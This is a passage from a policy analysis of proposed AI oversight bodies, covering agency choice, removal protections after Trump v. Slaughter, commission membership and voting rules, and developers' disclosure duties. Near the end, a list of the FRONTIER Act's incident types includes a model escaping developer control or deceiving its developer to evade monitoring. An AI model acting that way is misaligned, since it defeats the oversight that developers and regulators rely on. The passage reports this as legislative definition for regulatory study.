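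**Homeland Security.** The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. The department's cybersecurity agency helps water systems, hospitals and power grids defend themselves, so it would probably hear early about an attack that used AI. But testing models isn't the agency's main work, and the department's leaders also have to deal with immigration, border security and natural disasters. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill requires the department to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before ordering a shutdown. This partly makes up for those weaknesses, but consultation would take time in an emergency.

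**The National Security Agency (NSA).** The American AI Security Act has Commerce write the rules and the NSA test the models. Gottheimer, its sponsor, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. The NSA has the clearances and some of the government's best hackers. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to use a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on voluntary reviews spread responsibility more widely, giving instructions to the Treasury, the Defense Department and Homeland Security, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

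Jayapal's framework would create a National AI Charter Authority outside the existing departments. The authority would have no competing duties, such as promoting exports, but it would start with no staff and no experience. It would also have the least say over the largest and most important companies, because Congress would approve their charters itself.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, creates an office for frontier developers in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has experience examining powerful companies confidentially and has enforced detailed cybersecurity rules since 2017, but it has no comparable experience testing AI models. If a large bank were failing, the department's leaders would have to deal with that first. The law takes effect in January 2027, so the office has no record yet.

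*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal commission. Such a body could draw on the industry's knowledge, but its ties to the industry would make it hard to stay independent.

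Commerce is a defensible choice because building a testing team elsewhere could take years. Congress could also reduce the conflict with trade promotion by giving the final decision on a model to the head of the AI office, but FRONTIER gives it to the Secretary.

### CAISI has no law behind it

The Commerce Department set up CAISI without a law from Congress, so Lutnick could change its name and mission by announcement in June 2025, and he or a successor could close it the same way. CAISI also cannot make a developer hand over a model. Its testing agreements with the five companies last only as long as both sides want them, so a company could withdraw a week before releasing a worrying model and CAISI could do nothing about it.

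The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have formally established CAISI under a director appointed by the Secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. CAISI's AI security guidelines and standards would have stayed voluntary for companies. Obernolte then included the idea in a separate bill, which a House panel approved in late June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). The bill's text would give the Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" (House Science Committee, 2026). Saxena reported that none of that committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

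A statute matters most if CAISI has the power to give developers orders, as it would under the SAFE AI Act. Developers would almost certainly sue, and a court would first ask what law allowed the orders. A statute would also make CAISI harder to abolish and could require it to report its findings to Congress. It would do little to stop a Secretary from choosing a compliant director.

### The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act

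The July text of FRONTIER doesn't mention CAISI. It gives most of the government's work to the new Under Secretary. The U.S. House bill creates that office in a single line of its definitions, which provides only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official.

The Senate would not vote on the appointment, which is unusual because the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. At a confirmation hearing, senators could ask a nominee about ties to AI companies, and they could then refuse to confirm the nominee. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary could appoint a developer's former lobbyist on the day the bill became law. The bill requires private verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but the official who licenses them would face only the general ethics rules for federal employees.

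The text also sets no qualifications for the job, no term of office and no grounds for removal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), courts have long assumed that whoever appoints an official can also remove them, unless a statute provides otherwise. The Secretary could therefore dismiss the Under Secretary at any time, for any reason.

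Under the Constitution, Congress can waive Senate confirmation only for "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official. The Under Secretary would write binding rules for a whole industry, and the bill doesn't make clear whether the Secretary could overturn those rules. That gap might give developers an argument against the appointment in court, but it would probably fail. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that patent judges appointed by the Commerce Secretary had too much authority for inferior officers, because no superior could review their decisions. But in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court accepted the members of a health panel as inferior officers, partly because a Secretary could dismiss them at will. Senate confirmation would remove the doubt and give the Under Secretary more stature.

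A practical argument for skipping confirmation is that a slow one could use up most of the time allowed for writing rules. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to issue three sets of rules, on safety frameworks, private verifiers and which changes to a model count as substantial. Congress could avoid the problem by letting an acting official start the work.

The Under Secretary would be weakest in an emergency. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before making a finding, but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary could therefore suspend a model that the government's experts considered safe, or leave one in use that they considered dangerous. The developer could challenge a suspension in court, but if the Secretary left the model in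 use, there would be no order to challenge, and the public might never learn that the experts had disagreed.

It is unclear whether the November revision fixes any of these problems, because Trahan had published only a summary by late November. Lau and colleagues list changes on state laws, incident reports, and disclosures and audits about AI systems that help build new models, but none to who appoints the regulator.

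### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

A better bill could have the president nominate the Under Secretary and the Senate confirm the choice, but it could not stop the president from dismissing the official afterwards. The Constitution sets out how officials are appointed, but impeachment is the only way of removing them that it mentions, so the Supreme Court has had to decide when the president can dismiss them.

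In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it made an exception. The law allowed the president to fire an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, and President Franklin Roosevelt had cited none of these when he fired William Humphrey. The Court ruled against Roosevelt because it regarded the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", which meant the president had no constitutional right to control it. Congress went on to give dozens of agencies similar protection.

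Later rulings narrowed the exception. In 1988 the Court accepted that the FTC's powers were at least partly executive. In 2010 it struck down a double layer of protection from removal at a board that oversees company auditors. In 2020 it ruled that Congress could not protect the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. After that, Congress could make an AI regulator independent of the president only by having a commission lead it instead of a single head.

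*Trump v. Slaughter* also ended FTC commissioners' protection from removal. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a federal district court ordered her reinstatement. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. It held that the commissioners' protection is "contrary to the separation of powers enshrined in the Constitution" and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

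The holding covers only the FTC, but Roberts's reasoning applies much more broadly. He identified three of the agency's powers as executive: making rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing for penalties and other remedies. He added that an agency exercises executive power whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. By that test, a body that sets minimum standards for safety frameworks or orders a developer to withdraw a model would exercise executive power.

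Members of a body that exercises no executive power can still be protected from removal, and the Court did not rule on the Federal Reserve or specialised courts such as the Tax Court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continues. The Congressional Research Service describes that decision as upholding the governors' protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, mainly about Cook's right to respond before her dismissal. Either way, the decision would help an AI commission little. The Federal Reserve's special position depends on its resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, and an AI regulator has no similar predecessor.

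### Is presidential control a danger?

Roberts defended presidential control on democratic grounds, arguing that voters can remove a president who uses power badly but not a commissioner. He also doubted that independent agencies were ever free of politics, quoting a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. An AI commissioner with no reason to fear the White House might still fear the congressional committee that wrote the commission's budget. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the first modern independent agency dates from 1887, and that Congress and the courts had long treated the matter as settled.

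The argument for presidential control is strongest for decisions such as shutting down a model that millions of people use, because an elected leader should arguably have to answer for them. It is weaker if the president takes sides within the industry. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and in November Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. These episodes show how closely a president can become involved with individual companies, though not that Trump would misuse an AI regulator. A president with control over the regulator could fire its head the same day for refusing an order to punish or spare a company.

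Rules may also change more often. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in its client note *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), warns of greater swings in policy from one administration to the next. A developer might rebuild its safety testing to satisfy one president's regulator, and the next president's regulator might then drop the requirement.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about how much power the president would now hold. He thinks Congress has given agencies legislative and judicial powers as well as executive ones, and he wants the courts to return the legislative and judicial powers to Congress and the judiciary. FRONTIER could be vulnerable to a challenge on those grounds. Its verifiers would assess whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation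 for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. This definition gives little guidance on how to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. Congress could write a more exact test, but it would go out of date sooner.

### What Congress can still do

Congress can still set rules that make a commission harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests several, including a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision.

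| Rule | What it can still do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Spread vacancies over several years | Stop the president from dismissing a member early |
| Limit on members from one party | Stop the president from filling every seat with allies from one party | Make the president fill the other party's seats |
| Removal only for stated causes | Probably protect members of a purely advisory body | Protect members who make rules, issue orders or sue |
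| Senate confirmation | Let senators reject a nominee | Keep a confirmed member in office |
| Quorum | Stop one or two remaining members from acting alone | Make a depleted commission act |
| Supermajority vote | Give the minority members a veto | Let the commission act quickly |
| Public comment and written reasons | Give courts something to review | Stop a well-documented change of policy |

Party-balance and supermajority rules do much more to prevent misuse of an AI commission than to prevent neglect. Suppose a commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to issue an order. The president would need at least one vote from the other party to use the commission against a company. But a president who wanted to leave developers alone could fire both minority members, and the remaining three would not have enough votes to issue any orders. If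 the law instead required the votes of four-fifths of the members in office, those three could still act by voting together.

If vacancies left the commission without a quorum, the effect on developers would depend on whether they needed its approval before releasing a model. Under a licensing scheme, the commission could approve nothing, so companies would want the president to fill the seats. Developers would benefit from the vacancies if they were free to release models until the commission objected. A Congress worried about presidential neglect therefore has a reason to require approval before release, although a president could then delay a disfavoured company's model by leaving the seats empty.

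Congress could also separate fact-finding from enforcement. In *Slaughter*, the Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may do no more than help Congress legislate. A board that studied AI incidents and published its findings might keep its protection from removal, while a Secretary issued the orders. The Secretary would find it harder to ignore a danger that an independent board had described publicly. But forcing developers to hand over their models would probably be an exercise of executive power, so the board might have to rely on voluntary cooperation.

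If Congress still limited the president's power to remove members of a full AI commission, the courts would probably strike down the limit and leave the commission in place, as the Supreme Court did with the auditing board and the consumer bureau. The president would then control powers that Congress had meant for an independent body. Congress could prevent this by making the commission's powers lapse if the limit is struck down, but that could leave no regulator at all.

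The Court also did not settle how far its reasoning extends to lower officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president might now be able to dismiss officials whom a department head appoints, and that the ruling could affect civil service protections. If a president could fire the oversight body's scientists for reporting that a favoured company's model had failed a test, the decision-makers above them might never see an honest result.

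### Why state commissions differ

*Slaughter* concerns the president's power under the US Constitution, so it doesn't apply to governors. State constitutions have their own rules, and many divide executive power on purpose. California's voters elect the attorney general separately, for example, so the governor can't dismiss the official who enforces SB 53.

California's constitution gives the five members of its Public Utilities Commission staggered six-year terms. The legislature can remove a member only for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, and by a two-thirds vote of each house. In 2005 the California Supreme Court upheld the structure of the state's Coastal Commission, even though legislative leaders appoint most of its voting members. The legislature had given those members fixed terms after a lower court objected that the leaders could remove them at will.

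A state could therefore still create an AI commission whose members the governor can't remove at will. New York instead put its new office in a department whose head the governor appoints with the state senate's consent. State bodies have less access to classified intelligence than federal agencies, and Congress can take over their work through preemption. A federal law barring stricter state rules would move oversight away from the only regulators that legislators can still protect from dismissal.

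## Who sits on a commission and who appoints them

A law that creates a commission must specify who can serve on it and who appoints them. Academics would probably write different AI standards than company engineers would, and a governor who fills most of the seats has more influence than one who fills a few. Recent proposals differ widely on this, and California's SB 813 changed its approach twice in about six months.

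### Ways to set the membership

Legislators can reserve a seat for an interest group, such as business, labour or consumers. The member represents that group and isn't expected to be neutral, but the group is more likely to accept the commission's decisions. Legislators can also reserve a seat for an expert in a subject such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. Experts are well suited to technical decisions, but many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them.

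Some seats go to whoever holds a particular public office, such as state attorney general. These officials bring staff and legal experience, but they have little time and often send a deputy. A party-balance rule limits how many members can come from one party. Conflict-of-interest rules keep out people with certain jobs, investments or loyalties.

The table compares four bodies. In California, the Speaker leads the Assembly (the lower house), and the Senate Rules Committee makes appointments for the Senate (the upper house).

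| Body | Members | Who fills the seats | Term | Conflict rules for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Frontier Models (SB 1047), July 2024 text | 5 | Governor 3, Speaker 1, Senate Rules Committee 1 | None stated | None |
| Board of Frontier Models, final text | 9 | Governor 5, Speaker 2, Senate Rules Committee 2 | At the appointer's pleasure, for up to eight years in a row | No outside influence or instructions, incompatible work, or financial interest in a regulated entity |
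| National AI Commission, 2023 | 20 | President 8, four party leaders in Congress 3 each | Life of the commission | None |
| SB 813 commission, July 2026 text | 7 | Governor 4, Speaker 1, Senate Rules Committee 1; the Attorney General sits by office | Four years, renewable | None |
| EU scientific panel | Up to 60 | European Commission | Two years, renewable | Independence from AI providers, no instructions, public declaration of interests |

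### The Board of Frontier Models

SB 1047's board nearly doubled in size during the summer of 2024. In June the bill's author, Scott Wiener, promised the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection to add detail to the board's structure. The July text of the bill, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still gave the board only five seats. The Governor would have appointed three members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the AI industry, one from academia and one from the open-source community, the people who share models that anyone can download and modify. The Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee would each have filled one of the other two seats with anyone they chose.

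The version that the California Legislature passed in late August had nine seats. The Governor would still have filled the industry and open-source seats, plus three more for an expert in AI safety, an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Senate would have had to confirm all five appointees. The Speaker would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee would have appointed two members of any background.

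The larger board was better suited to its job because the three new experts' fields matched the harms the bill was meant to prevent. The industry's share of the votes fell from one in five to one in nine. The Governor still appointed a bare majority, five of nine members instead of three of five.

The final text also added conflict-of-interest rules. Members had to be free of "direct and indirect external influence", could not take instructions from anyone, and could not do work incompatible with the role. They also could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated, either when appointed or later.

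Most of this wording comes from European data protection law, by way of the statute that created California's privacy agency. AB 1700, a 2026 California bill, repeats the rule on influence and instructions for another proposed commission, according to the text on GovBuddy. The privacy agency departs from the usual pattern of appointments because the Governor chooses only two of its five board members.

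SB 1047 would have barred the Governor from telling board members how to vote, but this rule would have been hard to apply because members would have served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. The Governor could have replaced an appointee who voted the wrong way, so a member who wanted to stay on the board might have voted as the Governor wished without being told.

The other difficulty was the industry seat. An employee of OpenAI or Google could not have taken it, because a salary from a regulated developer is a financial interest. The remaining candidates were people from companies too small for the bill to cover and former employees of the large developers who had sold their shares. Either might have been a good choice, but a small company may depend on a large developer's models or compete with them. The bill also didn't define "financial interest" or set a minimum amount. Read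 literally, it might have excluded a professor whose retirement fund held Alphabet shares, and it was unclear whether a research grant from Alphabet counted.

### The National AI Commission

The *National AI Commission Act* (2023), a U.S. Congress bill, would have given each party ten of the commission's 20 seats and one of its two co-chairs. The top Republican and the top Democrat in each chamber would each have appointed three members. The president would have appointed the other eight, including two from each of two five-name lists supplied by the other party's leaders.

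If all 20 members voted, a majority would require 11 votes, so neither party could have adopted a report alone. That suits a study commission, whose recommendations are of little use if half of Congress ignores them. It would suit a regulator less well, because a ten-to-ten split on whether a model was dangerous would leave the regulator unable to act.

Every member needed a background in at least one of four areas: computer science or AI, civil society, "industry and workforce", and government. No single background could make up a majority, but ten of the 20 members could still have come from business. The bill didn't explain how to count someone who fitted two categories. If an AI company's chief scientist counted only as a computer scientist, people from the industry could have held more than half the seats. The bill didn't guarantee workers a seat either, because executives alone could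 have filled the "industry and workforce" category.

The bill had no conflict-of-interest rule, and the main federal conflict statute probably wouldn't have applied, because it covers the executive branch and this commission would have belonged to the legislative branch. The omission is easier to defend in a temporary body that only gives advice, but that advice can still be worth a lot of money to a company. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired an earlier body, the 15-member National Security Commission on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2021. Executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were also members. Its final report urged the government to spend far more on AI. The members without company jobs agreed, so the recommendation doesn't show that the executives were serving their employers, but readers had no easy way to tell whether they were.

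### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and can warn it that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. Members must have current scientific or technical expertise in AI. They may not seek or take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests.

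The EU's independence rule is wider than SB 1047's because it covers providers of AI systems of any size, not only the developers of the largest models. It could raise doubts about whether a professor is eligible if their university releases its own AI software. The EU can find members under a strict rule more easily than California could, since it recruits from across a continent and can accept candidates from outside it.

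Companies sit on a separate body, the advisory forum, alongside start-ups, civil society groups and academics. The Act requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Neither body has a vote when the European Commission decides whether to fine a developer or restrict a model.

The European Commission also chooses every member of the scientific panel, which could weaken the panel as a check on the Commission itself. If the AI Office were slow to act against a European company, for example, an expert who complained publicly might fear that the Commission would not renew their two-year term.

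### SB 813's seven seats

SB 813 reserved most of its commission's seats for representatives of particular interests. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2026 text let the Governor appoint five of the seven members. Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047, offered to support the bill if the legislature could appoint "a meaningful share" of the commission. It did not want one branch of government to have undue influence over standards that would affect the public, the industry and the government.

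Encode cited the law on the consortium planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster, as a model. Legislative leaders choose six of the consortium's 14 members (43%). Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to let the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee fill one seat each, together 29% of the commission.

| Seat | Who filled it in June | Who filled it in July |
|---|---|---|
| A business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
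| A business with fewer than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI | Governor | Governor |
| An academic who has researched AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker |
| Workers | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
| Accounting | President of the state accountancy board, or a designee | Governor, choosing an accountant with experience of auditing technology |
| Attorney General, or a designee | By office | By office |

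The Governor lost two seats but gained one, because another July amendment made the accounting seat a Governor's appointment. This gave the Governor four of the seven seats instead of three, which preserved the Governor's majority and left Encode's main concern unresolved. The committee listed the change with other responses to stakeholder feedback, separately from Encode's request, and it may have had nothing to do with the balance of power. An accountant who has audited technology is arguably a better choice than the president of the accountancy board.

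The accounting seat would also have given a third business interest a vote. The text required this member to represent "the accounting and auditing profession", and accounting firms hope to sell AI audits. The commission would have written the standards for those audits and the procedures for suspending auditors.

The terms of office would have helped the Governor too. All the appointed members would have served unstaggered four-year terms. Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and the commission had to exist by that July, so his successor would probably have filled all four of the Governor's seats at once. Those terms would have ended in mid-2031, a few months into the next gubernatorial term. The members would at least have had more security than those under SB 1047, because in California the appointer can't normally remove an official with a fixed term at will.

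Even if the legislature had not removed the commission in August, this bargaining might have had no effect, because the work would have passed to the new e-Safety Advisory Commission. GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) shows that this body also has seven members, four of them chosen by the Governor. But its purpose is to protect children online. Its members come from fields including paediatrics, child psychology, education and platform design, and none of them has to know about testing AI models. It reserves no seats for AI companies. The law also describes it as "purely advisory", which would have been unsuitable for a body writing audit standards.

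### Counting the votes

SB 813 set neither a quorum nor a voting rule. If all seven members attended and decisions needed a simple majority, four votes would have been enough. Under the June text, the Governor would have had five appointees and could have lost one of their votes and still won. Under the July text, the Governor would have had four, so if any of them disagreed, the other three would have needed support from the Speaker's member, the Senate's member or the Attorney General. Encode's request therefore reduced the Governor's control, even though the Governor's appointees kept a majority.

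The two business members could not have passed anything alone. Of the 35 possible groups of four members, the number needed for a majority, 10 include both of them, 20 include one and five include neither. A standard that both opposed would have needed votes from four of the other five members, so the two could have blocked it with two allies.

Two members gain influence by voting together. If each of the others is equally likely to vote yes or no, a single member changes the result only when the other six split evenly, about 31% of the time. Two members who always vote together change it when two or three of the other five vote yes, about 63% of the time. Real members don't vote at random, and the two businesses would not always agree. For example, a small company might oppose an expensive test that a large one could afford.

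The number of votes needed also depends on attendance. Where a law sets no rule, American law usually treats a majority of the members as a quorum and lets a majority of those present act. If that default applied, four members of SB 813's commission could have held a meeting and three of them could have adopted a standard. The table shows how many extra votes each group would need in both cases if all its members attended (or, for the June appointees, as many as the meeting has room for).

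| Group voting together | Seats | All seven present (four votes needed) | Four present (three votes needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor's appointees, June text | 5 | None, with one to spare | None, with one to spare |
| Governor's appointees, July text | 4 | None, with none to spare | None, with one to spare |
| Two business members | 2 | Two | One |
| Two business members and the accountant | 3 | One | None |
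| Civil society, workers and the Attorney General | 3 | One | None |

A small meeting would have helped the business members most. If both attended a four-person meeting, they could have vetoed anything the other two wanted to pass. The Governor's four appointees would also have gained, because they could have met without the other three members, who could not have made a quorum on their own. The legislature could have prevented both problems by setting the quorum at five. The Governor's appointees would then have needed at least one other member present, and at a five-person meeting the other three members could have outvoted the two business members. But three absences or vacancies, instead of four, would have stopped the commission from meeting.

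These counts treat each group as a bloc, which is probably least realistic for the Governor's appointees. The two business representatives, the accountant and the academic have little in common except that the Governor chose them. If the commission disagreed over how strict audits should be, the business representatives might want cheaper audits, while the civil society member, the workers' member and the Attorney General might want stricter ones. The accountant could go either way, since stricter audits cost companies more but earn auditors more. The academic's vote could then be decisive. The text required only "experience researching AI safety", which covers both people who fear that AI will cause human extinction and people who think that fear is a distraction. The Governor's choice between them might have shaped the standards more than any of the Governor's other appointments.

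### Should AI companies have a vote?

An earlier version of SB 813, from January 2026, reserved no seats for businesses. It appears as crossed-out text in CalMatters' collection. The commission would have had eight seats, one of them for someone with "a comprehensive understanding" of frontier models. The Governor would have filled six, and the Attorney General and the Director of Emergency Services would have held the other two. Members had to remain free of undue influence from the AI industry and could not work for a developer or deployer of AI during their terms.

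By June the bill had dropped those restrictions and reserved two seats for representatives of AI businesses, who would normally still work for them. A press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney called the future members "AI industry experts, academics, and public officials", but a representative's job differs from an expert's. An expert on model testing should say that a test works even if that is bad news for their employer, while a representative has a reason to stay quiet.

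The committee's July analysis doesn't explain the change, but the January rule was clearly too broad. The bill counted anyone who put an AI application to use in California as a deployer, so a university with a chatbot for students would have qualified. Its professors could not have served, even though the same text reserved a seat for educational and research institutions. The sponsors removed the ban, though they could have fixed this problem by limiting it to companies that sell AI.

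The main argument for industry seats is that people from the industry have knowledge that outsiders lack. Developers see their models months before anyone else does, and someone who has run safety tests at a frontier company can tell whether a proposed standard is practical. TechNet, the trade association, made this argument in 2025 about the private certifiers that SB 813 then proposed, worrying that academics would concentrate on what companies disclose and overlook internal work such as risk testing. Another argument is that companies might be more willing to follow rules that people from the industry helped to write, especially when the rules are nominally voluntary, as SB 813's standards were, and companies could ignore them.

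If workers have a seat because AI affects their jobs, companies can also reasonably ask why it is fair to exclude them when the standards apply to their products. Other members have interests too. Academics may rely on AI companies for research money or computing power, and advocacy groups raise funds by campaigning on these issues.

A commission member who works for an AI company would vote on that company's own regulation. A large developer might support a weak standard because it already complies, or a very expensive one because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. California's general conflict-of-interest law would probably have applied to members of SB 813's commission, but it would not have solved this problem. Its regulations make an exception for members appointed by law to represent an industry, as long as the decision affects the industry as a whole, and nearly every standard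 would affect the whole industry.

SB 813's business seats could have gone to companies that don't build frontier models. A business needed only to develop or deploy AI, so a supermarket chain with an AI ordering system could have filled the larger company's seat. This weakens the objection that AI developers would be regulating themselves, but it equally weakens the argument that business members would bring relevant knowledge, because a supermarket executive knows little about how to test a frontier model.

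On balance, the argument for giving industry a vote is weak for any body whose decisions bind developers. SB 813 already required the commission to consult AI companies as appropriate and to set up working groups, so the companies could have shared what they knew without reserved seats, which added only votes. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every use of AI, but two business representatives would have done little to fix that.

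The objection to letting industry members vote is weaker for a study commission, where a minority can publish its disagreement and Congress makes the final decision. It is strongest for a body that decides cases about particular companies, because an industry member would see rivals' secrets and help judge their cases.

### Ways to use industry's knowledge without giving it control

Many of the US Food and Drug Administration's expert advisory committees include industry representatives who can speak but not vote. An AI commission could also give industry non-voting seats. Industry members could warn that a test would take six months or leak dangerous information, and the voting members would have to decide whether to believe them. Companies could still influence the other members during deliberations, which may matter more than having a vote. Their representatives would also see the commission's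 plans early, so the law would need confidentiality rules.

Advisory panels, such as the EU's advisory forum, put more distance between companies and decisions. The final SB 813 takes this approach, creating no commission but requiring the state's Government Operations Agency to set up working groups that include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". Engineers are likely to know more about testing than lobbyists do, and competitors have the knowledge and motive to point out each other's false claims. They are less useful as a check when they all want the same thing, such as a later deadline. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, which makes it harder for the groups to influence the agency unnoticed.

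Members can sell their shares in AI companies before they join, as SB 1047 would have required. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the member may have to accept a low price. Selling also doesn't stop a member from hoping to return to the company later.

**Recusal.** A member can instead stay out of decisions that affect an employer or investment. This works well when a decision concerns one company. On SB 813's commission, for example, a member whose employer had hired an auditor could have sat out the decision on whether that auditor was fit to practise. Recusal works badly for general standards, because both business members would have had to sit out most of the commission's work. It can also have the same effect as a vote against. If two members sat out and any decision needed four votes, four of the remaining five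 would have to agree, so two could block a standard.

A law can set a waiting period before people from the industry join the commission, and another before they go back. The first is a particular problem in AI because frontier models change every few months, so an engineer who had been out of a laboratory for two years might know little about how developers now train and test them. The second doesn't have that drawback, but it may put off people who expect to need another job in the industry.

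Congress combined several of these methods in 2002, when it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise company auditors. Exactly two of its five members must be current or former certified accountants. All five must work full-time and give up other jobs, and an accountant can become chair only after at least five years out of practice. A similar AI commission could give two of its seven seats to former developers who own no shares in AI companies and have no other employer. They would have the same two votes as SB 813's business representatives, but they would not represent a company that paid them.

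## Powers to set standards, demand information and test models

An oversight body needs information about frontier models before it can act, but only the company that built a model has most of the important information about it. Legislators can require developers to register, publish their safety plans, report incidents, open their records to officials and hand over models for testing. Some bills also let the body set safety standards, which it can't do well without that information.

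The July text of FRONTIER, a U.S. House bill, would require developers to produce five kinds of document besides their yearly audits. This text gives more detail than the summary of the bill's November revision.

| Document | Which developers | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration statement | Large | Yearly, and when details change | Under Secretary; the public gets a list of registered companies |
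| Safety framework | Large | Reviewed yearly | Public, with redactions; Under Secretary gets the full text |
| Model report | All | By the day of release | Public, with redactions; Under Secretary gets the full text |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in |
| Incident report | All | Within 72 hours | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in |

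### Registration and ownership

A large developer would need a current registration statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would list the company's names, offices, contacts and main owners. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company would have to name only owners of 50% or more. Securities law already requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% in publicly traded companies, which may explain the difference.

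Ownership matters partly because developers invest in one another. For example, Google builds frontier models and also owns part of Anthropic, so an official who restricts one company's model may help or hurt another's investment. The bill doesn't make clear whether the public list would include owners.

The main gap is that developers in the lowest tier don't have to register. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI but earned almost nothing would have to report to the government when it released a model, but not before. If it used the model only internally, the Under Secretary might not know the model existed until something went wrong. President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with this by requiring the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

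Regulators can also find unknown developers through the companies that rent out computing power. The version of SB 1047 that the California Legislature passed would have required operators of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to assess whether a customer planned to train a model covered by the law. At that theoretical maximum, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The requirement would not have revealed a developer that owned its own chips.

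### Frameworks and model reports

A FRONTIER safety framework must explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer must follow its framework but can change it, and has 30 days after a significant change to publish a justification. A company whose new model exceeded its own threshold could therefore raise the threshold, release the model the same day and publish its justification up to 30 days later, unless the Under Secretary's minimum requirements prevented this.

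The model report covers a model's intended uses, any restrictions on it and the results of the developer's risk assessments. A developer can publish it on the day of release, so officials might have no time to read it before the model is released. The smallest developers' reports are also likely to contain little detail, because the report must include the assessments carried out under a developer's framework, and developers in the lowest tier don't need to have one.

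Developers could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that might endanger the public. They would have to justify each redaction and send the Under Secretary the full text. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full text only on request.

However, the bill contradicts itself about whether the Under Secretary gets the full yearly audit report. One provision gives access to a redacted copy, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of any document they redact before publication. Developers would presumably prefer to provide only the redacted copy, and the passages they removed might be those that describe their weakest controls.

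### Incident reports

FRONTIER defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

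Only the second item on FRONTIER's list requires anyone to have suffered harm. California's SB 53 has a similar list, but it counts stolen model weights or a loss of control only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Officials would therefore learn of many more near misses under FRONTIER.

The 72 hours start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The June draft of the Great American AI Act allowed 15 days for an ordinary report, as SB 53 does and the AI Kill Switch Act would.

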